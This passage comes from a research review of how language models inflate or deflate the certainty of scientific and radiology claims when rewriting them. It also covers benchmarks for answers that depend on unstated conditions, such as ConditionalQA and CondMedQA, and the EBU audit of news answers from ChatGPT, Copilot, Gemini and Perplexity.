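For the main validation, 129 people recruited online compared the texts in 240 pairs from the two science tasks. Each person judged 20 pairs, so each pair received about 11 ratings. The raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement read like kappa) of about 0.25. The judge still matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did, with a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.34 between one person's ratings and those of the other raters.

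This makes the judge a fair substitute for one ordinary reader. Its average results over hundreds of sentences are informative, but its judgment of a single sentence is weak evidence, because another reader could easily disagree.

The correlation shows that the judge and the raters put the pairs in a roughly similar order, but it doesn't validate the percentages, because they may draw the line between "no clear difference" and a slight one in different places. The distortion rate depends heavily on that line. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" answers, distortion in the news-style rewrites fell from between 44% and 75% to between 4% and 16%. Four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, so the direction of the shift is better established than its frequency. None of the 240 pairs came from radiology, so the judge's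 sentence-level results there were not checked against human readers.

### Results by task and model

The scientific material was 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED, a dataset that pairs research findings with news reports and social media posts about them. Each model paraphrased every finding and also rewrote it as a New York Times journalist would. The medical material was 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. The models paraphrased these and rewrote them in plain language. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty, which most sentences in such reports do not.

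The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty shifted. The last two columns give the number of inflated rewrites for each deflated one.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Inflated per deflated, science | Inflated per deflated, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
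| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science sentences. In radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty much more often than it lowered it, and Llama was the only model that mostly lowered it.

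Llama's results may partly reflect the choice of judge. Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with an older program trained on human ratings of certainty. It detected less distortion overall, but the same differences between tasks and subjects. By this measure, Llama inflated certainty in 21.7% of the science paraphrases and deflated it in 11.6%. In radiology paraphrases, it inflated certainty in 11.8% and deflated it in 1.2%, the reverse of the judge's result.

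Some of the inflated paraphrases change a claim substantially. One source sentence began "If a birth is a positive life event" and said that the happiness from having a child "may be" strongest the first time. Gemini dropped both the condition and the hedge, writing "Considering birth as a positive life event" and that the happiness "is" strongest then. In another study, researchers concluded that 12 weeks of vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women with diabetes. Claude wrote that the programme "significantly reduced" it.

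The news task caused more distortion for every model, partly because of how journalists write. For a source sentence in which studies "provide evidence" for a treatment, Claude, Gemini and Qwen all wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" it, while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase. Human journalists also drop hedges, but the news sentences that SPICED pairs with these findings had a distortion rate of only 23.9% on the same measure. The comparison is loose because those journalists had other aims and may have known more about the research than one sentence contains.

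Shortening a sentence also removes hedges, and shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate the certainty of their source. But shortening doesn't explain all of the inflation, because several models still inflated certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of their source's length.

Another possible explanation is that hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, while the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. If limited room were the only cause, the two ranges would be about the same.

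Distortion was lower in radiology than in science. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have seen many general scientific claims in training and may fall back on familiar, confident wording, whereas a particular patient's X-ray is new to them. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts differed. The science paraphrase prompt told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they had to reword each hedge. The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such instruction, and the plain-language prompt told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

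### Larger models

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the families on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. They report total and upward distortion, and the difference between the two is the share distorted downward.

| Model | News: inflated (%) | News: deflated (%) | Radiology: inflated (%) | Radiology: deflated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
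| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

On the news task, the larger Claude models inflated fewer findings. GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4 inflated or deflated a similar number of findings in total, but the full model deflated twice as many as it inflated. Similarly, Liao and colleagues found that GPT versions from 5.2 onwards softened authors' claims more often than earlier versions did when revising papers for peer review. On radiology text, however, GPT-5.4 inflated findings more often than it deflated them.

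These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the Claude and Gemini models also belong to different releases. The experiments ran from March to May 2026, and newer GPT and Claude models have come out since.

### Repeated rewriting

Text can pass through a model more than once, for example when someone asks for a simpler version of a model-written summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own previous output for five rounds and compared every version with the original source. In science, most of the distortion appeared in the first round and then levelled off. In radiology, the inflated share kept growing, by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The deflated share barely changed.

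Repeated rewriting sometimes removed uncertainty gradually. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Later versions rarely restored the lost uncertainty, probably because a model that sees only the latest version has no evidence that the radiologist was unsure.

That should also be true of scientific findings, where inflation did not keep growing. Belem and colleagues suggest that a difference in the source texts may have contributed. The radiology texts contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty (4.84 per 100 words, against 1.54), so more hedges were left to lose in later rounds. The radiology figure was higher partly because they chose reports that contained uncertain wording.

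Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran much longer chains and measured the loss of facts. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, the text described a bus being fined $50,000. Chains through French lost far less. Facts also disappeared steadily when models repeatedly rephrased news articles in English, so translation was not the only cause.

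### Whole abstracts and reports

Belem and colleagues extended the test to 500 academic abstracts from 2020 and the full findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The models paraphrased each abstract or summarised it in one sentence, and they paraphrased or simplified each findings section. The judge matched claims between each original and its rewrite, then compared their certainty.

| Model | Abstracts: claims with changed certainty (%) | Abstracts: inflated per deflated | Radiology: sentences with changed certainty (%) | Radiology: inflated per deflated |
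|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8 | 11.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.8 | 10.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The lean toward certainty is much stronger in the abstracts than in single sentences, but the evidence for it is weaker. No independent human raters checked the version of the judge used for abstracts. For radiology, the researchers built 160 test pairs with known shifts, then used the same pairs to improve the judge's instructions. They had no equivalent test for abstracts.

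Most sentences in a full radiology findings section are plain descriptions that express little doubt, whereas half of those in the single-sentence test expressed uncertainty. The low radiology rates therefore don't mean that models handle hedges better in long texts. The method also compares only claims that appear in both texts, so it doesn't count a change in certainty when a summary drops the sentence containing the source's main reservation.

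### Asking models to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested whether simple instructions would reduce distortion on the two science tasks. They added, in turn, instructions to preserve the original's meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion across the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

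The instruction about certainty mostly changed the direction of the errors. With only the first two instructions, models inflated certainty in 24.6% of the paraphrases and deflated it in about 18%. Adding this third instruction reduced inflation to 19.4% but raised deflation to nearly 21%. Two in five paraphrases still had a different certainty from their source, but a user who checked only the average would miss this because the two kinds of error were about equally common.

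Some of the remaining 40% is probably noise, since the judge reported shifts in 13% of the pairs designed to match. Conflicting instructions in the prompt may also have contributed. Models writing paraphrases still had to avoid the source's phrases while preserving its certainty, and the easiest way to preserve "may" is to copy it. The researchers never tested the certainty instruction alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

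### Whether a model's own beliefs explain the shifts

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they accept and weaken claims they doubt, and found no meaningful relationship between a model's support for a claim and the shift in certainty when it rewrote the claim (a rank correlation of about −0.1). To measure support, they asked models what they believed about each of the scientific findings and combined each answer's stance and certainty into one score.

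If beliefs were the main cause, the correlation should have been clearly positive. However, the test depends on the models reporting their beliefs accurately, and it did not cover radiology. Belem and colleagues leave open two other explanations, that models learn the writing habits of each genre and that preference training rewards confident text.

### The conflict over temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they advise people to consider 0 for important summaries. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding (temperature 0) increased distortion of certainty on the science tasks by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. Most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty.

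In a third study, Mohamed and colleagues repeatedly translated 30 news articles between English and French at five temperatures. At temperatures near 0, the text lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised, while at 1.0 it kept losing facts. This seems to support Peters and Chin-Yee, but the three studies differ in several ways.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues | Mohamed and colleagues |
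|---|---|---|---|
| What they measured | broad conclusions | changes in certainty | facts that survived |
| Task | summarising abstracts | rewriting single findings | repeated translation |
| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1, without the least likely words | five, from almost 0 to 1 |
| Models | from 2025 or earlier | five, released between 2024 and 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Effect of low temperature | fewer broad conclusions | more distortion, mostly upward | fewer facts lost |

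The different measures could explain the whole conflict. A summary that reports a result in the past tense but drops "may" does not count as broader under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, but the judge used by Belem and colleagues would probably rate it as inflated. Greedy decoding could therefore keep a summary closer to the source's tense and subject while removing more of its hedges.

The tasks could matter as much. A model summarising an abstract can stay close to the source by reusing its sentences, and a low temperature may encourage that. In the other study, models were told to paraphrase the source without using its phrases. If the most probable replacement for a cautious phrase is a confident one, greedy decoding will choose it every time, whereas random sampling will sometimes produce a hedge. None of the studies tested this explanation.

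An experiment could settle the question by having the same models both summarise abstracts and rewrite single findings at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Llama 3.3 70B would be a good model to start with because it appears in both studies and showed the largest increase under greedy decoding. Outputs vary at temperatures above 0, so each source would need several rewrites at those settings. Researchers would score every output for scope and certainty without knowing its temperature. If low temperature narrowed scope but raised certainty in the same outputs, both findings would be supported. If scope and certainty moved together within each task but in opposite directions between tasks, the task would explain why the studies disagree. Until someone runs such a test, setting the temperature to 0 is not a safe way to preserve hedges.

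### Other studies of meaning change in rewriting

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared model edits with people's own revisions. The study used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's second draft. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. The researchers represented each essay's meaning as a set of numbers and measured how far each revision shifted it. Students' revisions shifted the essays slightly and in varied directions, while the models shifted them further and in a shared direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections or minimal edits.

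This measure can't distinguish a lost hedge from a change of topic or style, but one of the paper's examples shows how much a grammar edit can change a student's meaning. The student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also added the condition that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

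In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and about half could use GPT-4o mini. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among those who relied heavily on the model than among those without access. Heavy users thus committed to an answer less often, which is the opposite of overstating certainty. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

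Models seem to express more certainty when asked to make a text more persuasive. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific manuscripts, reports a preliminary test in which two models were asked to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions lost hedges or added unsupported numbers or comparisons. Stricter rules helped, but one model still removed 29 hedges and the other 11. The paragraphs were invented, and asking for "compelling" text encourages stronger claims, so the test doesn't show how ordinary editing affects certainty.

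Some models retract claims when asked to criticize a text before revising it. Liao and colleagues had models review a paragraph from a paper, revise it in response to their own review, and repeat the process twice. After one round, three recent GPT versions had retracted 11% to 25% of the original claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. In one case, a model changed "this network has better stability properties" to a statement that the authors "do not claim" this. When the models only polished the text for three rounds, they retracted almost nothing.

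Readers can notice when rewriting changes how certain a text sounds. Liao and colleagues asked four doctoral students to rate how certain 20 paragraphs sounded after GPT-6-astra had rewritten them. Polished versions averaged 4.35 out of 5, and versions that answered a reviewer's likely concerns averaged 3.38.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) provides some evidence from everyday use by comparing AI-drafted notes of medical visits with the versions clinicians approved. Among the passages clinicians replaced, 4,803 had hedging only in the approved version and 3,135 had it only in the draft. The drafts may therefore have sounded too certain more often than too doubtful. But most replaced passages had no hedging in either version, and the counts don't show what the doctor or patient said during the visit. Clinicians could have added some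 of the hedges because they later had doubts, even though the draft was faithful to the conversation.

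## Benchmarks for questions whose answers depend on conditions

When someone asks whether they qualify for a benefit, the right answer depends on the official rules and on what they have said about their situation. *Conditional QA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) gives the example of Ann, who lives in the UK, has lost her husband to cancer and asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. The government page requires a claimant to have been close to the deceased, which Ann was as his wife, and to be arranging a funeral in the UK. It also warns that she might not get the payment if another of his close relatives is in work. Ann hasn't said whether she is arranging a funeral in the UK or whether any of those relatives has a job. A good answer is that she can get the payment if the funeral is in the UK, but perhaps not if one of those relatives is in work.

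A model that tells Ann widows can't claim is wrong, while one that answers only "yes" is partly right but omits the conditions, and "Q if P" does not entail "Q". Ann could rely on that "yes", bury her husband abroad and lose the payment. A test that checks only for "yes" would mark the answer correct, so researchers have built tests that also score the conditions.

### ConditionalQA and its scoring

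Sun and colleagues' dataset, ConditionalQA, has 3,427 questions about 652 UK government web pages. Crowd workers in the UK saw only a page's section titles and opening subsection, then invented a situation and asked a question about it. Because they hadn't read the full page, their scenarios leave out relevant details and include irrelevant ones, as real enquiries do. A second group of workers read the full page and recorded every answer that could apply, along with any conditions the scenario left open. Only 803 of the questions have an answer with conditions.

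A system has to give the answers and pick out their conditions, each of which is a whole paragraph, list item or table row from the page. The score for one answer is

score = (1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0) × F1 of its conditions

F1 combines precision, the share of listed conditions that are correct, with recall, the share of required conditions that the system listed. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose an answer requires three conditions, and a system gives the right answer but lists only two of them, plus one incorrect condition. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 and the answer's score are both 0.67. The table shows how other lists of conditions change a correct answer's score.

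| Conditions required | Conditions listed | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | two correct, one false | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| three | none | | 0 | 0 |
| one | one correct, two false | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| none | none | | | 1 |
| none | one | 0 | | 0 |

If a question has several reference answers, the scorer averages over them. Ann's question has two, a "yes" and a "no", each with its own condition. A system that gave only the "yes", with the condition about a UK funeral, would score 0.5. Giving more answers than the reference contains also lowers the score.

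A right answer without its required conditions scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so researchers also report a score that ignores conditions. The gap between the two scores shows how many points a system lost through errors in its conditions, but not whether it listed too few or too many.

### Early systems that listed no conditions

Sun and colleagues adapted three systems to the task, and all three scored best overall when they listed no conditions. More than three-quarters of the questions need none, so an empty list is usually correct. The strongest system, FiD, scored 44.4 out of 100 for its answers alone and 35.0 when conditions were also scored. On questions with conditional answers, those scores were 45.2 and 4.7. The second score was above zero only because some of those questions also have an answer that needs no conditions.

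Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2022) report in *Reasoning over Logically Interacted Conditions for Question Answering* that training FiD only on questions with conditional answers raised its recall of conditions from 2.6% to 63%. However, its precision was only 12.8%, so about seven in eight of the conditions it listed were wrong.

The table compares these systems with two later ones and with people. All the systems in it are now history.

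| | All questions: answer | All questions: with conditions | Conditional questions: answer | Conditional questions: with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (2021) | 44.4 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 4.7 |
| TReasoner (2022) | 57.2 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 with Chain of Condition (2024) | 64.6 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 18.9 |
| People | 82.6 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 48.3 |

The people answered only 80 questions, with written instructions and ten examples but little training. Their score of 48.3 on conditional questions suggests that the reference lists are hard to reproduce exactly, even for careful readers, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. GPT-3.5 had an easier task than the other systems because it received only the relevant sections of each page.

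### Conditions joined by "and" and "or"

The way rules combine conditions determines which unknown ones belong in an answer. If a claimant must meet all of a group of conditions, the answer has to name each one that is still unknown. If any one of them is enough, a single met condition makes the others irrelevant. *Chain of Condition* (Lin, Lai and Feng, 2024) gives the example of a childbirth benefit that requires a claimant's partner either to be the child's biological father or to have lived with her for at least three years. Once she says that he is the father, the answer shouldn't include the three-year condition.

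TReasoner, which Sun and colleagues built in 2022, judges each condition separately against the user's situation and then combines the judgements. They tested it on artificial puzzles as well as on ConditionalQA. When letters stood for the conditions in the puzzles, FiD identified the open ones almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98.7. When ordinary sentences replaced the letters, FiD fell to 80.4, while TReasoner reached 91.3. FiD could therefore handle the logic but had more trouble recognising whether, for example, "Tom is 65 years old" meets the condition "aged 59½ or older".

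Chain of Condition divides the work in a similar way, but uses general-purpose chatbots without training them for the task. The model first finds the conditions in the document and works out whether "and" or "or" joins them. It then checks whether the user's description meets, contradicts or doesn't mention each one. A short program combines the results and lists the conditions still unresolved, and the model uses the checks to write its answer.

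When Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 do the combining instead of the program, its answers were just as accurate, but its score with conditions fell from 52.9 to 36.7. GPT-4 with the full method scored 70.8 for answers and 56.9 with conditions.

Those results depend on the model receiving the right sections of the page. GPT-3.5 scored 48.5 with conditions when it read whole pages and 42.1 when a search program chose the passages, partly because the search missed some conditions. Long lists remained difficult even with the right sections. The F1 of GPT-3.5's lists was 84.5 for questions with at most one required condition and 31.6 for those with three or more.

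### Several documents at once

*MDCR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 scholarship and job descriptions to test questions whose answers depend on conditions in several documents. For each invented applicant, a model must determine from two to five descriptions whether the applicant can get at least one of the awards or jobs, whether they can get all of them, and the largest number they can get. It must also list every set of conditions not mentioned in the applicant's profile that, if met, would make its answer true.

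Conditions in different documents can conflict. One scholarship in the dataset requires a first-class degree or a higher degree, while another is for students about to finish high school, so nobody can win both. A model that checks each scholarship separately will miss the conflict.

GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested, gave the right short answer 76.4% of the time when it saw no worked example. Its lists of conditions had an F1 of 46.8 when each set had to match exactly, and 60.8 with credit for partial matches. Chen and colleagues then examined a sample of errors from GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and found three main faults in the lists:

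- In 62% of cases, the list left out a condition that the applicant hadn't mentioned.
- In 27%, it included a condition that the applicant already met.
- In 30%, it included conditions for a scholarship or job that the applicant could not get.

A list could have more than one fault. When the researchers told the models the conditions, how they related to each other and which ones the applicant met, the first figure fell to 38% and the second to 9%. The third didn't improve, as the models still listed conditions for awards they had enough information to rule out.

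### Questions that are ambiguous until a condition is stated

Sometimes the missing condition concerns what the question means. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CondAmbigQA*, ask who was king of England in 1688. They give James II for the period before the Glorious Revolution and William III for the period after it. (William accepted the crown in February 1689 by the modern calendar, which was still 1688 in the calendar England then used, so the answer also depends on the calendar.)

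Their dataset has 200 such questions, each with 20 extracts from Wikipedia. A model must state the condition behind each reading of the question, give the answer for that reading and cite the extracts that support it. Another model scores the result from 0 to 1 against a reference.

Answers scored higher when conditions were stated. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.13 when it answered directly, 0.30 when it first identified the conditions itself and 0.39 when it was given the reference conditions. But a condition can contain the answer. When asked for the capital of France, Qwen2.5 wrote the condition "Paris as the current capital". If any of the reference conditions are like this, some of the gain from supplying them comes from supplying the answers.

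The small models scored just over 0.3 for identifying conditions, while GPT-4o and GLM4-Plus, a large Chinese model, mostly scored about 0.45 to 0.50. GPT-4o had an advantage because it wrote the first drafts of the reference conditions and answers, which human annotators then corrected.

### Results for current models

The results above for MDCR, Chain of Condition and CondAmbigQA all come from models released before 2025. Even *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), which tested a new method on ConditionalQA, used no model newer than GPT-4o.

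In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) tested three more recent models on the 285 public development questions from ConditionalQA, giving them the full policy page with each question. In the table, responses that the scoring program could not parse count as zero.

| Model | Readable responses | Answer | Answer with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 285 | 58.6 | 34.6 |
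| GPT-6 Luna | 261 | 47.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 232 | 47.2 | 34.6 |

These scores are lower than GPT-4's with Chain of Condition, but they don't show that models have become worse at the task. GPT-4 was given worked examples and only the relevant sections, while the newer models were given a single prompt and whole pages. An answer also had to match the reference word for word to count as correct. Haiku scored 65.8 on a looser measure that gives credit for shared words. The unreadable responses were formatting failures, and Gemma's scores would be 58.0 and 42.5 without them.

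The large gap between the two columns does carry over from the older results. All three models lost at least a quarter of their score when the scoring included conditions, although Xiao and Cai had set them to reason at length before answering. None of the three is its developer's most capable model, so these results don't show how well the strongest current models name missing conditions.

### Legal and medical questions

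Current models apply conditional rules well when they have all the facts. Xiao and Cai also tested the three models on 96 questions from SARA, a set of US tax cases in which the model reads the law and the details of a case and calculates the tax owed. Each model gave between 87 and 91 acceptable answers after the researchers corrected a scoring program that had deleted decimal points, though an answer could be about 10% off and still pass. On 300 harder tax-return problems, the models matched the corrected reference on 220 to 261.

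The right medical test or treatment can depend on conditions such as the patient's age. For suspected appendicitis, for example, doctors prefer a CT scan in adults but ultrasound in children, to avoid radiation. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces CondMedQA, a test of 100 such questions. GPT-5.2 matched the reference answer on 44% of them when it worked from retrieved passages in the usual way. It matched 82% with a system that recorded the conditions attached to each medical fact and then removed any fact that didn't apply to the patient. Without the removal step, it matched 57%.

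The lower figures probably exaggerate how often GPT-5.2 chose the wrong treatment or test. Without any passages, it matched 22% of the answers exactly, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, matched 30%. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Llama on the measure that gives credit for shared words, so exact matching seems to have counted some of its answers as wrong only because of their wording. The reference answers are also open to dispute. Three annotators with medical expertise reviewed 30 of the questions, and all three agreed on whether the answer was accurate for only two-thirds of them.

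In both the tax cases and CondMedQA, the user supplies the fact that decides the answer. A model can therefore do well on them and still tell a patient to take a drug without adding "unless you are pregnant". Parekh and colleagues' system doesn't prevent this mistake, because it removes a treatment only if the question shows that the patient fails one of the treatment's conditions. If the user doesn't mention pregnancy, the treatment stays in, and the model that writes the final answer may leave out the condition. CondMedQA doesn't test whether it does.

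### Listing conditions that the user already meets

A model can avoid omitting conditions by listing every condition on the page. Ann has already said that the dead man was her husband, but the model might still tell her that she qualifies if she was close to the deceased, if the funeral is in the UK and if no other close relative is in work. This answer would pass a general check of faithfulness to the source, because every part of it agrees with the page. However, it leaves Ann to work out which conditions still need checking, and she may wonder whether being his wife is enough.

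GPT-3.5 listed more conditions with its conditional answers, an average of 1.67 instead of 1.27, when Lin and colleagues removed the step in which it first identifies all the conditions. Its score with conditions also fell.

Haiku 5.5's scores show that it also listed conditions where the reference had none. Only 63 of the 285 questions have conditional answers, so if Haiku had answered all 63 correctly but listed no correct condition for any of them, counting conditions would have lowered its score by 22.1 points. Its score fell by 24.0 points, so some of the loss must come from the other questions, where any listed condition is an error. If Haiku answered the 63 questions about as well as the rest, faulty lists on them could explain only about 13 of the 24 points. The other two models lost less than 13 points each, so this calculation can't show whether they also listed conditions where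 the reference had none.

Some of these "errors" may be faults in the reference answers. In one question that Xiao and Cai examined, a worker named Lucy asks who can come with her to a grievance meeting, other than a colleague or her union representative, "if our HR policy allows them to". The correct answer is a family member or a Citizens Advice worker, with no conditions, because Lucy's question already assumes that HR permits it. The reference lists all four people and makes the Citizens Advice worker conditional on HR's rules. A model that answered correctly would score 0.25, because it would get credit for two of the four people, then lose one of those credits for listing no condition. Xiao and Cai selected such cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

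ConditionalQA's scoring also gives a correct answer 0 whether it omits the one condition required or adds one condition where none is required. For someone claiming a benefit, the omission will usually be worse, because a missing condition can lead to a rejected claim, while an unnecessary one takes a moment to check. A benchmark for benefits advice could give recall more weight than precision, although too much weight on recall would reward models for copying out every rule.

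A model can also ask the user about the open conditions. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces BeNYfits, a test in which a model reads the requirements for public benefits, questions the user and then decides whether the user is eligible. The model should do this in as few turns as possible, so asking for information the user has already given counts against it.

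Even then, a model has to distinguish a condition that the user doesn't meet from one that the user hasn't mentioned. ShARC, an older test of this skill, contains two identical enquiries about a benefit for Native American students in which the user hasn't said whether they are Native American. Xiao and Cai found that the reference answer is a question about this in one case and "No" in the other.

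## Audits of deployed assistants and studies of their readers

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave a model the text to restate, but an assistant such as ChatGPT usually searches the web and chooses its own sources when people ask it about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well four assistants do this. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. Missing or wrong sources were the most common fault, and the audit has no separate count of lost qualifications.

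### How journalists rated the answers

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They took the questions from their audiences' real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not try to trick the assistants. They used the free versions with default settings, as most people do. The test differed from ordinary use in that each prompt asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block the assistants from their websites lifted the blocks.

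At the broadcasters, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked every fault rated significant.

The table gives the percentage of answers with significant faults on four of the criteria, calculated from the EBU's counts.

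| Assistant | Factual accuracy | Missing context | Opinion not distinguished from fact | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| Copilot | 18 | 23 | 6 | 15 |
| Gemini | 14 | 13 | 6 | 72 |
| Perplexity | 16 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| All four | 17 | 14 | 6 | 31 |

The EBU's own headline figure for accuracy problems is 20%, because it also counts answers that seriously misquoted someone. Journalists also looked for opinions or value judgements that assistants had added to a broadcaster's reporting, and found significant examples in 6% of the answers that used or mentioned that reporting.

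The 45% figure is a poor guide to how often assistants misstate what their sources say, because it also counts sourcing errors, such as giving no link, linking to an irrelevant page or crediting a broadcaster with something it never published. An answer without links can still state every limit on a claim. Gemini had a significant error of some kind in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, yet it had the fewest serious factual errors. It produced more than half of the significant sourcing errors, and 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page.

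### Where lost qualifications appear in the results

A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), classifies the faults that the journalists found, and lost qualifications fall under several of its headings. Accuracy covers claims with the wrong scope, and context covers omitted details and failures to convey how certain a claim is. Opinions presented as facts have their own heading. An over-confident tone is an "operational" problem, which the journalists did not score, and no heading covers dropped conditions. A claim stronger than its source could also count as a sourcing fault, because the journalists had to say whether the cited sources supported the answer.

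Most of these headings also cover faults unrelated to qualifications. The accuracy figure includes answers that named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and the context figure includes answers that left out a major event or one side of a debate. The two percentages are therefore not estimates of how often answers lost qualifications. They are not upper limits either, because the journalists may have rated many lost qualifications as minor. The journalists found minor context faults in a further 31% of answers.

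The figure for opinion and fact comes closest to measuring attribution, which is one kind of qualification. Journalists found significant faults of this kind in 176 answers and minor ones in another 474, or 17%. In 107 of the 176, the fault involved content from the journalist's own organisation, which the journalist was well placed to check. But the criterion also covers opinions that an assistant credited to the wrong person, so some of the 176 answers gave a wrong attribution rather than omitting one.

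The results for individual questions suggest that assistants do worse when a good answer needs qualifications. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant faults in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 38% of answers to "Is climate change getting better?". They found such faults in 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. A good answer about Orbán has to state who calls him a dictator and who disagrees, while the World Cup answer is a single number. However, some of the questions with the worst results concerned fast-moving news, where out-of-date information was a common problem.

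Copilot's answers lacked necessary context about twice as often as those of the other assistants, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because they were the shortest. That explanation fits the finding by Belem and colleagues that shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty, though a short answer can also lack context without inflating certainty.

Several broadcasters complained that the assistants sounded sure of everything. A BBC journalist wrote that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when the right answer was "we don't know". The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added. But an assistant can express doubt without refusing to answer, and the journalists who commented on tone did not count how often the assistants sounded too sure.

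### How far to trust the ratings

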